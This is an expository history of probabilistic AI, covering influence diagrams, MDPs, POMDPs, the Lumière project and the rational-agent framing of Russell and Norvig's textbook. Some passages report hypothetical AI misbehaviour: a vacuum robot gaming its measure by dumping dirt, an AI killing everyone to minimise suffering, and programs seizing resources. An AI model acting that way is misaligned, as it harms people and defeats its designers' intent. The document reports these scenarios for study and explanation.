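The alarm network covers 32 possible worlds, one for each combination of its five variables, whereas the ideal Bayesian agent that Bostrom describes starts with every way the world could be. The network's 0.001 chance of an alarm without a burglary or earthquake covers cases such as a cat setting it off, but no amount of evidence will add a cat to the network's possible causes. Pathfinder had the same limit. Its probabilities for 63 diseases always added up to 1, so it would have diagnosed a patient who had some other disease with one of those 63. Pathfinder IV did better in one test case because its designers had split a disease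 into two subtypes, which the older program could not have done itself. Programs that learn networks from data also usually choose only the arrows between variables that a person has picked.

Heckerman suspected that the method suited experts because people have limited memories. A specialist, he argued, must already have simplified the subject into a manageable number of links, and the network only has to record them. If he is right, the success of networks like Pathfinder is weaker evidence that the world is sparsely connected than Pearl's argument implies. It also gives little reason to expect equal success at tasks such as recognising a face, where no expert can name the variables.

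A network has no goals either. It can give a probability of 0.284 for a burglary, but whether to call the police also depends on how bad it would be to ignore a real burglar or waste an officer's time, and the network's ten numbers don't measure that. A designer has to add actions and utilities, for example by extending the network to an influence diagram. Pathfinder had a table of utilities, which it used to recommend the finding that a pathologist should look for next. Heckerman did not let it choose a diagnosis when several diseases were still possible, because the utilities were for a typical patient and real patients differ in what they want.

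## Planning as the maximisation of expected utility

Decision analysts, who advise governments and companies on hard choices, already had a diagram that included actions and utilities. Ronald Howard of Stanford and his colleague James Matheson invented this influence diagram in the 1970s. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used one in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and measure the value of the information gathered by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The problem had too many scenarios for a decision tree, which needs a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events.

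### Adding decisions to a network

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of node. A square node stands for a decision, and its values are the available actions. An outcome node holds a utility for every combination of action and circumstances. In Heckerman's example, a host chooses between an outdoor and an indoor party. Arrows run from the weather and the location to the outcome, but not from the location to the weather, because moving the party does not change the weather. The numbers match those of the umbrella example. An indoor party has a utility of 0.8 in any weather and an outdoor one has an expected utility of 0.7, so the host should hold the party indoors.

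If the host can check a forecast first, the diagram gets another arrow, from the forecast to the decision. Suppose an outdoor party is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, an indoor party is worth 0.8 in either, the chance of sun is 70%, and the forecast is right 80% of the time. A forecast of sun raises the chance of sun to 90%, so the host moves the party outdoors. A forecast of rain lowers it to 37%, so the party stays inside. Averaged over both forecasts, the host's expected utility is 0.864, up from 0.8 without a forecast. The forecast is worth the difference, 0.064, and the host should consult it if doing so reduces utility by less than that. The analysts of 1973 wanted the same kind of figure for their intelligence reports.

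The host has to supply the utilities, and Heckerman describes a method for this that he learned from Howard, his doctoral adviser. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The host then chooses between an indoor party for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u and the worst otherwise. The utility of the indoor party is the value of u at which the host has no preference between the two.

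A version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof uses the same device to show why anyone should maximise expected utility. The host replaces every outcome of an action with the equivalent gamble, then multiplies out the probabilities until each action is a single chance of getting the best outcome. That chance is the action's expected utility, and anyone would prefer a larger chance. The argument assumes that preferences are not circular, that a suitable u always exists, that equivalent options can replace one another, and that the host gets no pleasure from gambling itself. Heckerman acknowledges that people often break these rules, but offers them as rules a decision maker ought to follow.

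How much AI owes to this work is in dispute. Heckerman says that Pearl heard Howard talk about influence diagrams and then began working on his own networks. *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, credits Howard and Matheson with "a substantial impact" on AI research. Pearl, in *Influence diagrams* (2005), judged their original influence "only mild", because Howard and Matheson had not worked out the formal theory that lets a program use such a diagram efficiently. Heckerman was Howard's student and Pearl was defending his own contribution, so neither is neutral. But the dispute is mainly about who deserves credit for the networks. The utilities came from decision analysis, which had taken them from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and this supports the common-source claim.

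### Decisions that follow one another

The host makes one decision, but a robot makes thousands, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. AI researchers borrowed a model for this from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, supply lines and the like. Richard Bellman introduced the Markov decision process (MDP) in the 1950s, and Howard, the co-inventor of influence diagrams, published an important method for solving it in 1960. An MDP consists of:

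- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the immediate reward for taking action a in state s

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. A solution is a *policy*, which gives an action for every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. If the process has no fixed end, the total could be infinite, so the designer multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the agent waits for it. This is equivalent to assuming that the robot has a small chance of breaking down permanently at each step.

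The value V(s) of a state is the expected total reward of an agent that starts there and acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]

The best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and average value of the states it may lead to. The equation is circular because V appears on both sides. *Value iteration* gets round this by starting with a guess, such as zero for every state, and using it on the right-hand side to calculate better values. It repeats this with each new set of values until they hardly change. If the first guess is zero, the values after ten rounds are the best totals an agent can expect from ten steps.

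*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a long survey of these methods for AI researchers, uses the example of an office robot that brings coffee and mail. In one version, the robot receives a reward of 3 for each step with no unmet coffee request and 1 for each step with no undelivered mail. Fetching always works, as does delivering mail, but an attempt to deliver coffee succeeds only 30% of the time. The robot starts with empty hands, a coffee request and some mail to collect.

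With two steps left, the robot should fetch the mail and deliver it for a guaranteed reward of 1, because a single attempt to deliver coffee is worth only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With three steps left, it should fetch the coffee. It then has two attempts, and a success on the first would earn the reward of 3 twice, so the plan is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43, compared with 2 for the mail. The order of the errands depends on the rewards, the probabilities and the time left, rather than on a rule written by a programmer.

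Most earlier planning programs were given a goal, such as "the mail is on the desk", and looked for a sequence of actions certain to achieve it, assuming that every action would work as expected. Boutilier and colleagues show that such problems are special cases of MDPs in which only reaching the goal is rewarded. They also argue that goals suit the office robot poorly, because new requests keep arriving. A planner that has reached its goal has no reason to prepare for the next request, whereas a robot that maximises reward will wait in the coffee room if requests are frequent and unmet ones carry a large penalty. Even so, in 1999 they felt they had to answer AI researchers who doubted that MDPs could handle problems of a realistic size.

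### When the agent cannot see the state

An MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but a robot in a corridor often does not, because one junction looks much like another. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research to a wide AI audience.

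An agent in a POMDP keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each state the world might be in. After each action it works out where the action has probably taken it, and then corrects this prediction by Bayes's rule in view of what it observes:

new belief in s′ = P(observation | s′, a) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × old belief in s, divided by the total over all s′

For example, a robot is in a corridor of four squares. The third square holds the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot knows only that it isn't at the goal, so it gives each of the other squares a probability of one third. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west, and it still does not see the goal. If it had started in the second square, it would probably have seen the goal, so it changes the probabilities for squares one, two and four to 10%, 45% and 45%. After another attempt with the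 same result, they are 10%, 16% and 74%, and the robot is probably against the eastern wall.

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the belief state contains everything useful in the agent's history. Two robots with the same belief state should act alike, even if one has wandered for an hour and the other has just been switched on. This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are belief states, so the Bellman equation still applies. They admit that it looks odd for the agent to seem to earn a reward merely for believing it is in a good state. This does no harm as long as the designer's model of the world is correct, because the agent's beliefs are then right on average.

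### The tiger problem

Their best-known example has an agent standing in front of two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and both arrangements are equally likely at first. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of -100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of -1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves at random and the game begins again.

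| Lead of sounds from one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 |

Opening a door at once has an expected value of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45. After one sound, the agent picks the right door 85% of the time, but the expected value is still 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second sound from the same side makes the expected value positive. If the second sound comes from the other side, the agent is back at 50%.

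The best policy over an unlimited run is to listen until the tiger has made two more sounds on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the expected reward for opening the door from 6.7 to 9.4, but the agent would earn less per step, even before any discounting. With a lead of two, it listens 2.7 times on average and earns about 4.0 per door after the penalty for listening, taking 3.7 steps for each door. With a lead of three, it earns about 5.2 per door but takes 5.2 steps.

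The policy also depends on how many steps remain and how reliable listening is. With only two steps left, the agent never opens a door on the first, even if it is certain where the tiger is, because the tiger would then move and the agent would have to use its last step to listen again. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent waits until it has heard the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before opening a door.

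Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. In the tiger problem, the agent compares the expected reward of listening with that of opening a door. It listens because listening has the higher expected reward, not because anyone programmed it to be curious. If listening carried a penalty of 100, the same program would open a door at random. Early safety writers later applied this kind of reasoning to more dangerous behaviour, as in Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. However, a person had included listening in the tiger problem's list of actions and specified its reliability. The agent worked out when to listen, but it could not have discovered that listening was possible.

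### The cost of an exact answer

An MDP is easy to solve if it has few states. Each round of value iteration takes time proportional to the number of actions multiplied by the square of the number of states. But every yes-or-no feature of the world doubles the number of states. The full version of the office robot has five locations, five levels of tidiness in the laboratory, and four yes-or-no features for the coffee and mail. This makes 400 states, and a table of the probabilities of moving between them has 160,000 entries.

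Boutilier and colleagues survey ways to shrink such tables using Pearl's idea that most things depend directly on only a few others. One method uses a Bayesian network with two copies of each feature, one for the present and one for the next step, and arrows from the first copy to the second. For a robot that follows one particular policy, 118 numbers can replace the 160,000. Some of the remaining tables have patterns that allow them to be shrunk further. The table for whether a coffee request is still open after an attempted delivery has 20 rows but only three different cases.

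A short description of a problem does not guarantee a short solution, because the best action may still depend on all the features at once. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues had not yet seen evidence that such descriptions made planning for POMDPs much faster.

POMDPs are far harder to solve than MDPs because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations. In the tiger problem there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most of these plans are useless. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are best for at least one belief state, and much of the skill in solving POMDPs is in discarding the rest early. Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm was faster than earlier ones, but they reported that it became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. With approximate methods they found a very good policy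 for a robot in a hallway with 89 states.

Better programming cannot fully remove this difficulty. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than the NP-hard ones in Cooper's theorem on Bayesian networks. With an unlimited number of steps, no program can find an exact answer in every case, although with discounting a program can get arbitrarily close by planning far enough ahead. Like Cooper's theorem, these results concern the worst case, and many real problems are easier.

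### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Versions of these methods did reach the public. In 1993 Horvitz, Heckerman and others at Microsoft began the Lumière project, which aimed to work out what a person using a program was trying to do and whether they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 1998, describes the studies that the project started with. Volunteers worked on tasks in Excel while an expert in another room followed their screen and typed advice, which the volunteers believed came from an experimental help system that was watching them. The experts could often work out what someone wanted, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice did harm. Volunteers took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The expert took this as a sign that the guess had been right and gave more of the same advice.

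The team built what they had learned into a Bayesian network for Excel that covered about 40 kinds of problem. Its evidence included pausing after a burst of activity, wandering through menus and undoing recent actions, as well as about 600 words that it could recognise in typed questions. Older actions are weaker evidence of a user's current aim, so experts estimated how quickly each clue should lose weight. The program calculated how likely each problem was and how likely the user was to want help at that moment. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window offered advice, and if the user ignored it, the window disappeared with a short apology.

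By setting the threshold with a slider, users supplied a utility. Suppose an unwanted interruption is four times as bad as welcome help is good. Interrupting then has a positive expected utility only if the probability that the user wants help is above 80%. Someone who hates interruptions will set the slider higher, which does not change the probabilities the program assigns to what they are doing.

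In 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character (a paperclip by default) that offered help in its Office programs. Its Bayesian networks covered thousands of possible goals, many more than the prototype's, but modelled them more simply. The Assistant kept no record of a user's skills, considered only a few recent actions, and analysed typed words separately from actions. It also left out the prototype's reasoning about when to interrupt, and used its Bayesian networks only when a user asked for help. Microsoft's page on *The Lumiere Project* describes the prototypes as the basis for "components of" the Assistant.

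The unprompted tips came from simple rules that the Office team had added. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried the tips would distract people. Many users came to dislike the Assistant, so he had a reason to distance his work from it. But the 1998 paper, which the researchers wrote while they were still working with the Office division, reports the same omission. People who encountered the paradigm through this product therefore saw how it forms beliefs but not how it uses them to make decisions.

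### Separate parts

The tiger agent, the office robot and the Lumière prototype have the same structure. One part represents what the agent believes about the world, and another represents what counts as a good outcome. A general procedure, which is not specific to any task, combines the two to choose an action. An engineer can therefore change one part without changing the others. If the penalty for meeting the tiger is 10 instead of 100, the same procedure opens a door after a single sound, although the agent is still 85% sure where the tiger is.

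People supply the utilities. The host answers questions about gambles, the robot's designer decides that coffee is worth three times as much as mail, and the spreadsheet user moves a slider. The procedure cannot check whether these numbers express what the person wanted, and they can be awkward to write. Boutilier and colleagues mention an instruction that mail should never wait more than ten minutes. A reward that depends only on whether mail is waiting cannot express this, so the designer has to add the length of the wait to the description of the state.

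This layout is a convention for stating problems, and a machine that solves them does not have to follow it. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best policy for the tiger problem fits into a small diagram that an agent can follow without calculating any probabilities. The diagram works as a counter with five settings, from two sounds ahead on the left to two ahead on the right. The agent moves the counter after each sound and opens a door when the counter reaches either end. It behaves exactly like an agent that maximises expected utility, although the counter stores neither the 85% nor the 100. This matters for the later claim that an advanced AI will *have* a utility function.

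## The rational agent in the textbooks

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines a rational agent by what it does and leaves open how it works inside. By this definition, the five-setting counter that solves the tiger problem is as much a rational agent as a program that works out every probability. Russell and Norvig chose this definition over three others.

### Four ways to define AI

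In the first chapter of the third edition, *Introduction* (2010), Russell and Norvig sort eight definitions of AI from other books by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure success against people or an ideal.

| | Compared with people | Compared with an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Allen Newell and Herbert Simon checked the steps of their General Problem Solver against those of human subjects | Logicians write programs that draw only valid conclusions |
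| Acting | Alan Turing proposed a test in which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell it from a person | Engineers build agents that do the right thing, given what they know |

Russell and Norvig choose acting rationally as their approach to AI for two reasons. It is more general than valid thinking, because drawing conclusions is only one way to act well. Someone who touches a hot stove does better to pull back at once than to reason about it. It also suits scientific work better than imitating people, because rationality has an exact mathematical definition, while human behaviour is the product of one species' particular history. They compare the Turing test to asking aircraft engineers to build a machine that flies so much like a pigeon that it fools other pigeons. In a footnote they suggest that "computational rationality" would have been a more precise name for the field.

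Both reasons concern what makes a good research programme. They don't support a prediction that the first very capable machines will be built this way, and Russell and Norvig don't claim otherwise.

### What makes an agent rational

A rational agent, in their words, "acts so as to achieve the best outcome", or the best expected outcome under uncertainty. The second chapter makes this precise. An agent receives *percepts*, the inputs from its sensors, and its *agent function* assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. The designer chooses a *performance measure*, which scores what happens in the world. The agent is rational if, for each history, it picks the action with the highest expected score, given that history and its initial knowledge.

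Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. There are four possible percepts, and therefore more than a million possible histories of ten percepts. But a short program covers them all by sucking if the square is dirty and otherwise moving to the other one.

Whether this program is rational depends on the measure. Suppose that dirt never comes back and that each clean square earns a point at every step. Once both squares are clean, the program earns two points a step, the most any program could earn. If each move also loses a point, the program earns only one point a step, because it keeps moving between the squares. A better program would stop, but it would have to remember that the other square is clean, and the simple program has no memory. A third measure, a point for every load of dirt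 sucked up, rewards a robot that empties its bag on the floor and starts again. Beginners therefore learned in the second chapter that a machine can score well on its measure without doing what its owner wants. Early safety writers made the same point about far more powerful machines.

The lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, which follow the textbook, add a warning that a rational agent can still fail because it lacks information or has bad luck. They also arrange agents in order of increasing generality. A simple reflex agent reacts to the present percept, and another kind of reflex agent also keeps track of the state of the world. A goal-based agent considers where its actions will lead, and a utility-based agent weighs how good each result would be. Only the utility-based agent, the most general of these designs, contains a utility function, which is its internal version of the performance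 measure set by the designer. So a reader of the textbook had no reason to think that every rational machine contains a utility function.

### How much of the book is about probability

The idea of an agent runs through the whole book, but probability and decision theory fill a limited part of it. The chapters of the four editions divide as follows:

| Subject | 1995 | 2003 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
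| Introduction and agents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Search, games and constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logic, knowledge and planning | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Probability and decisions | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Learning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Language, vision and robotics | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Philosophy and the future | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 27 | 27 | 28 |

Logic and planning had twice as many chapters as probability and decisions in the 1995 edition, and still had more in the 2010 edition, where they took up 246 of the 1,052 pages, compared with 213 for probability and decisions. The page count somewhat understates the role of probability, because the chapters on learning, speech and robots also use methods from the probability and decision chapters. Even so, most of the book is about other subjects.

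In the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, neural networks shared a chapter with learning Bayesian networks, then called belief networks. By the 2010 edition they had a ten-page section in a chapter on learning from examples, about a twentieth of the space given to probability and decisions. Deep learning had its own chapter in the 2020 edition, and its use in language processing had another. Probability and decisions also reached their largest share of the book in 2020, well after neural networks had overtaken Bayesian methods in speech and vision, because Russell and Norvig added chapters on probabilistic programming and on decisions that involve several agents.

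In the first chapter of the 2010 edition, Russell and Norvig write that the Bayesian network approach "now dominates AI research on uncertain reasoning and expert systems", a claim they had also made in 2003. The claim covers one branch of AI and doesn't establish how well that branch represented the whole field. They also credit Pearl's 1988 book with a new acceptance of both probability and decision theory, and report that hidden Markov models, a simple kind of Bayesian network that unfolds over time, had come to dominate speech recognition. They treat neural networks as one statistical technique among several, to use when it suits the problem. The timeline in the lecture slides dates the return of neural networks to 1985–95 and the resurgence of probability to "1988–", with no end date.

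In the preface to *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig explain that they have fitted the field into a common framework instead of presenting each branch in its own terms, and they apologise to researchers who may find their branch hard to recognise. In the second edition, they propose the rational agent as a view that could reunite the rest of AI with fields such as vision and robotics, which had drifted away. A reader could easily have mistaken this proposal for a description of the field as it was.

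Devika Subramanian, a computer scientist at Cornell, welcomed the proposal. Subramanian (1994), in *A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text*, called the book the first attempt to present AI's technical achievements to a broad scientific audience in terms of agents acting in the real world. She judged the chapters on uncertainty "by far the best tutorial exposition" of probability and belief networks. She was working with Russell on the theory of rational agents at the time, so she was not a detached judge. But her remark that the agent chapter explains *why* people built the algorithms they did is a fair account of its appeal. A lecturer could also ignore the agent framing, since a method for searching a game tree works the same whether or not anyone describes the program as an agent.

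### The other textbooks

Russell and Norvig name two other textbooks that took up the agent view, both from 1998. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher who had worked on early robots, organised *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* around a series of increasingly capable agents. The first agents only react, and the third chapter introduces neural networks as part of this stage. Later agents plan, and then reason in logic. Two of the book's 25 chapters cover uncertainty and Bayesian networks.

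In *Computational Intelligence: A Logical Approach*, David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel defined their subject as "the study of the design of intelligent agents". They built the book on a logical language that they extend step by step. One of its twelve chapters covers uncertain knowledge, including belief networks and decisions. Poole was a prominent researcher on probabilistic reasoning, so the small share probably reflects what they thought beginners should learn first.

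*Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009), by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman, is mainly about probability and has little about agents. Most of its more than 1,200 pages cover how to represent a distribution as a graph, compute with it and learn it from data. Utilities and decisions come near the end, in two of 24 chapters. Koller and Friedman wrote for advanced students who wanted to model data from fields such as biology and vision, and these students could use Bayesian networks for years without asking what goals a machine should have.

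Of these books, Russell and Norvig's comes closest to describing the machine that the early safety writers imagined, because it fully covers both representing beliefs as probabilities and choosing actions to maximise expected utility. It was also by far the most widely used.

### How many students it reached

More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook by 2003, according to the preface of the second. The 2010 preface refers to a list of over 1,000 schools that had used the book. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) ranks the book as the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science and gives the number of universities as 1,200. The author's note in Russell's later book for general readers puts the number at over 1,300.

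These figures probably all come from the list that the authors kept on their website. The authors had a reason to want a long list, but it named the schools and linked to many of the courses, so anyone could check it. It counts schools that had ever used the book and does not show what share of all AI courses used it.

The number of schools also doesn't show how small the classes once were. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls that his AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990, compared with more than 900 when he was writing. Few students are likely to have read the whole book. Russell and Norvig estimate that each chapter takes about a week of lectures, so the full book takes two semesters, and they suggest that shorter courses select chapters. A student on a one-semester course would almost certainly have learned about the rational agent in the first weeks, but might never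 have reached the decision theory in chapters 16 and 17.

### Perfect rationality and its cost

Russell and Norvig immediately qualify the definition. Always doing the right thing, which they call *perfect rationality*, is not feasible in complicated environments because it requires too much computation. The results on Bayesian networks and POMDPs are examples of this problem. Russell and Norvig still use perfect rationality as a working hypothesis for most of the book because it simplifies the analysis.

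Near the end, in a section of about two pages with the title "Are We Going in the Right Direction?", they ask what should replace it. One candidate is an agent that would eventually reach the right answer, however long it took. A chess program of this kind might find the perfect move long after its clock had run out. Another comes from Herbert Simon, who held that people settle for an option that is good enough. Russell and Norvig object that "good enough" is too vague to build a theory on. They favour *bounded optimality*, which Russell and Subramanian had set out in 1995 in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. The difference from perfect rationality lies in what the designer chooses from:

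- perfect rationality: choose the agent function f with the highest V(f)
- bounded optimality: choose, from the programs p that machine M can run, the one with the highest V(p running on M)

An agent's value, V, is its expected score by the performance measure in a given kind of environment. The perfectly rational agent has the highest value of all conceivable patterns of behaviour, including those that no computer could produce in time. A bounded optimal program is the best program for a particular machine, and delays lower its score because the world changes while it runs. A machine with limited memory always has at least one such program, whereas the perfectly rational agent may be impossible to build.

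Russell and Subramanian illustrated their theory with a machine that sorts letters. Suppose a correctly sorted letter earns 1 point and any other earns nothing. Half the letters reach the sorting gate within 0.5 seconds and the other half within 2 seconds. One program reads an address in 0.2 seconds and is right 90% of the time. Another takes 1 second and is right 99% of the time.

| Program | Points per letter |
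|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.90 |
| Careful only | 0.495 |
| Fast first, then careful if time remains | 0.945 |
| Spend 0.4 seconds deciding which to use, then use it | 0.495 |

The careful program does worse than the fast one because it misses the deadline for half the letters. Running both in turn is the best of the four options, since the machine can use the fast answer whenever the careful program doesn't finish. If the computer were ten times faster, the careful program would finish in 0.1 seconds and the best choice would change. So a program is bounded optimal only for a particular machine and a particular stream of letters.

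The last row shows the weakness of an older idea, in which the agent itself chooses its deliberation step by step. Russell had developed this approach with Eric Wefald in *Do the Right Thing* (1991), and I. J. Good had proposed a similar standard earlier. The agent treats each computation as an action and thinks further only if the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the time lost. But working this out also takes time. In the example, the program makes the right choice for every letter but scores no better than the careful program, because after 0.4 seconds of deciding it is too late to read an urgent one. Looking only one step ahead causes another problem, since a single computation may be useless when two together would change the decision. Bounded optimality moves the problem to the designer, who can compare whole programs before the machine starts work. The best program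 may or may not deliberate about its own thinking.

The best program for a machine is very hard to find, and even a slightly faster processor may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine once the problems are complex enough. This makes it possible to prove general results. For example, suppose a program can always use more time to give a better answer, but nobody knows when the deadline will fall. The machine can run it for 1 millisecond, then from the start for 2, then for 4, doubling each time and keeping the latest answer. Whatever the deadline, a machine four times as fast is enough for this method to match a rival that runs on the original machine and knows the deadline in advance. If the deadline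 falls at 100 milliseconds, the longest completed run lasted 32, which on the faster machine is as much work as the original machine does in 128.

A bounded optimal program does not have to store probabilities or utilities, and for some machines a table of reflexes will be best. This idea came from the same people who made the rational agent famous, though it is very different from an AI that reasons explicitly from coherent beliefs to the best action. But students learned about perfect rationality in the first week and used it for most of the course, while bounded optimality appeared in the second-to-last section of a book that few courses finished.

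### Risks from advanced AI

The first edition ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". Russell recalls that it mentioned good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusions. The second edition added a section on the ethics of AI.

The third edition was the first to cite Yudkowsky and Omohundro, each for a 2008 paper. Russell and Norvig mention them in the opening chapter, next to a short description of AGI as the search for a universal algorithm that can learn and act in any environment. They return to both men in chapter 26, in three and a half pages on the possible end of the human race. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, welcomed the "mainstream academic exposure". Russell and Norvig also thank both men, among many others, for suggestions about the book.

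Russell and Norvig trace the risks to parts of a rational agent. The agent may estimate the state of the world wrongly, as when a missile defence system mistakenly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. It may have the wrong utility function. Their example is an AI that seeks to minimise human suffering, with a reward that adds up over time as in an MDP. If every year in which people exist contains some suffering, each of those years has a negative reward, while every year without people has a reward of zero. The best policy is then to kill everyone as soon as possible. Finally, learning may turn the agent into something its designers did not intend, which Russell and Norvig consider the most serious risk and the only one specific to AI. Here they quote Good on the intelligence explosion.

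Their remedy starts from Yudkowsky's advice to design friendliness in from the beginning while expecting the design to have flaws. They add that a fixed utility function is not enough, because a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. They treat the task as mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested agents, and use the phrase "checks and balances". This framing is theirs; Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with getting the goals of a single AI right. They take the warning about the chess program from Omohundro and add a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis might seize the Earth's resources to build more computers.

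The 2010 edition is weak evidence that mainstream AI had reached the same worries on its own, because Russell and Norvig were partly repeating the safety writers. Russell remembers that in 2010 the people who took such risks seriously were mostly outsiders. He himself became convinced only by 2013. Still, the passage shows that the argument easily fitted the textbook's account of an agent. Russell and Norvig were not expecting AGI soon. They found comparisons between the raw power of computers and brains uninformative, because even with an almost unlimited computer, researchers would not know how to match the brain's intelligence.

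The fourth edition builds the warning into the definition itself. Pearson, the publisher, lists new sections on privacy, fairness, the future of work and safe AI. More important, Russell and Norvig drop the earlier editions' assumption that the designer gives the machine a fixed and complete objective. They call this assumption the *standard model*. The machine may now be uncertain what the people it works for want, and has to learn this while acting sensibly.

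The agent still maximises expected utility, but it now averages over several utility functions that its owner might have, weighted by their probabilities. It can then calculate the value of asking the owner a question, just as the party host can calculate the value of a weather forecast. The designer still has to supply a prior over what people might want and a model of how their words and actions reveal it.

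## How much of AI was Bayesian, and what its researchers expected

The success of Russell and Norvig's textbook does not show how other researchers thought about intelligence, because its rational agent was partly a proposal. The research those researchers published and the work they honoured are better evidence.

### Papers and prizes

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), an MIT Technology Review article, tracks the words in the abstract of every paper in the AI section of the research-paper site arXiv from 1993 to November 2018. The biggest change Hao found was a shift from hand-written rules to machine learning by the early 2000s. Among the hundred most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. Researchers did not agree on one kind of machine learning, and Hao describes "steady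 competition" through the 1990s and 2000s among neural networks, Bayesian networks, Markov methods, evolutionary algorithms and support vector machines.

At the end of the article she names one dominant technique for each decade, with Bayesian networks in the 1990s and support vector machines in the 2000s. This fits badly with steady competition among techniques. If it is roughly right, though, Bayesian networks were past their peak when Omohundro lectured in 2008, and someone extrapolating from the most popular technique of that year would have predicted better classifiers, which have no goals.

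Hao warns that arXiv holds only a fraction of each year's work. Many old papers from the Uncertainty in AI conference also did not reach arXiv until 2013, including Heckerman's analysis of certainty factors, which he presented in 1985. A count by upload date puts these papers in the wrong decade, so it probably understates how much Bayesian work there was in the 1990s.

The UAI conference served an active speciality. It has met every year since 1985, according to AUAI, the association that runs it. AUAI's *Submission Stats* (2015) list 291 submissions and 99 accepted papers, in a year when NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, accepted about 400. By then, 120 of the UAI submissions were about learning and only 10 were about representation, the subject on which Pearl had made his name.

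The Bayesian share of AI looks larger when measured by prizes. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives a career research award, which Pearl received for work on "heuristic search, reasoning under uncertainty, and causality" (IJCAI, 1999). The six earlier winners, among them John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Minsky, were known for other methods. IJCAI's prize for young scientists, the Computers and Thought Award, went to Russell in 1995, Kaelbling in 1997 and Koller in 2001, when IJCAI (2001) cited her work on probabilistic reasoning, machine learning and computational game theory. IJCAI (2018) lists twelve winners from 1991 to 2009. Five of them, these three plus Carlos Guestrin and Andrew Ng, had worked mainly on probability or on decisions over time. Most of the others worked on robots, planning, or groups of agents that bargain and cooperate.

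### The rival methods

An AI researcher could have a distinguished career without using Bayes's rule. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second. It scored positions, much as a utility function scores outcomes, but did not use probabilities. Logical methods also remained strong. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman turned planning problems into very large sets of constraints on true-or-false variables, which fast general-purpose programs could then solve.

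Support vector machines and boosting, two of the most successful learning methods of the period, minimise error and need no prior beliefs. A support vector machine that filters spam treats each email as a point in space and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between spam and ordinary mail. It outputs "spam" or "not spam", with no degree of belief. Boosting combines many crude rules. If the first rule misclassifies three of ten equally weighted training messages, the program raises the weight of each of those three from 10% to 16.7% and lowers that of the other seven to 7.1%, so the three make up half the total. The next rule therefore has to do well on them. At the end all the rules vote, and the more accurate ones count for more.

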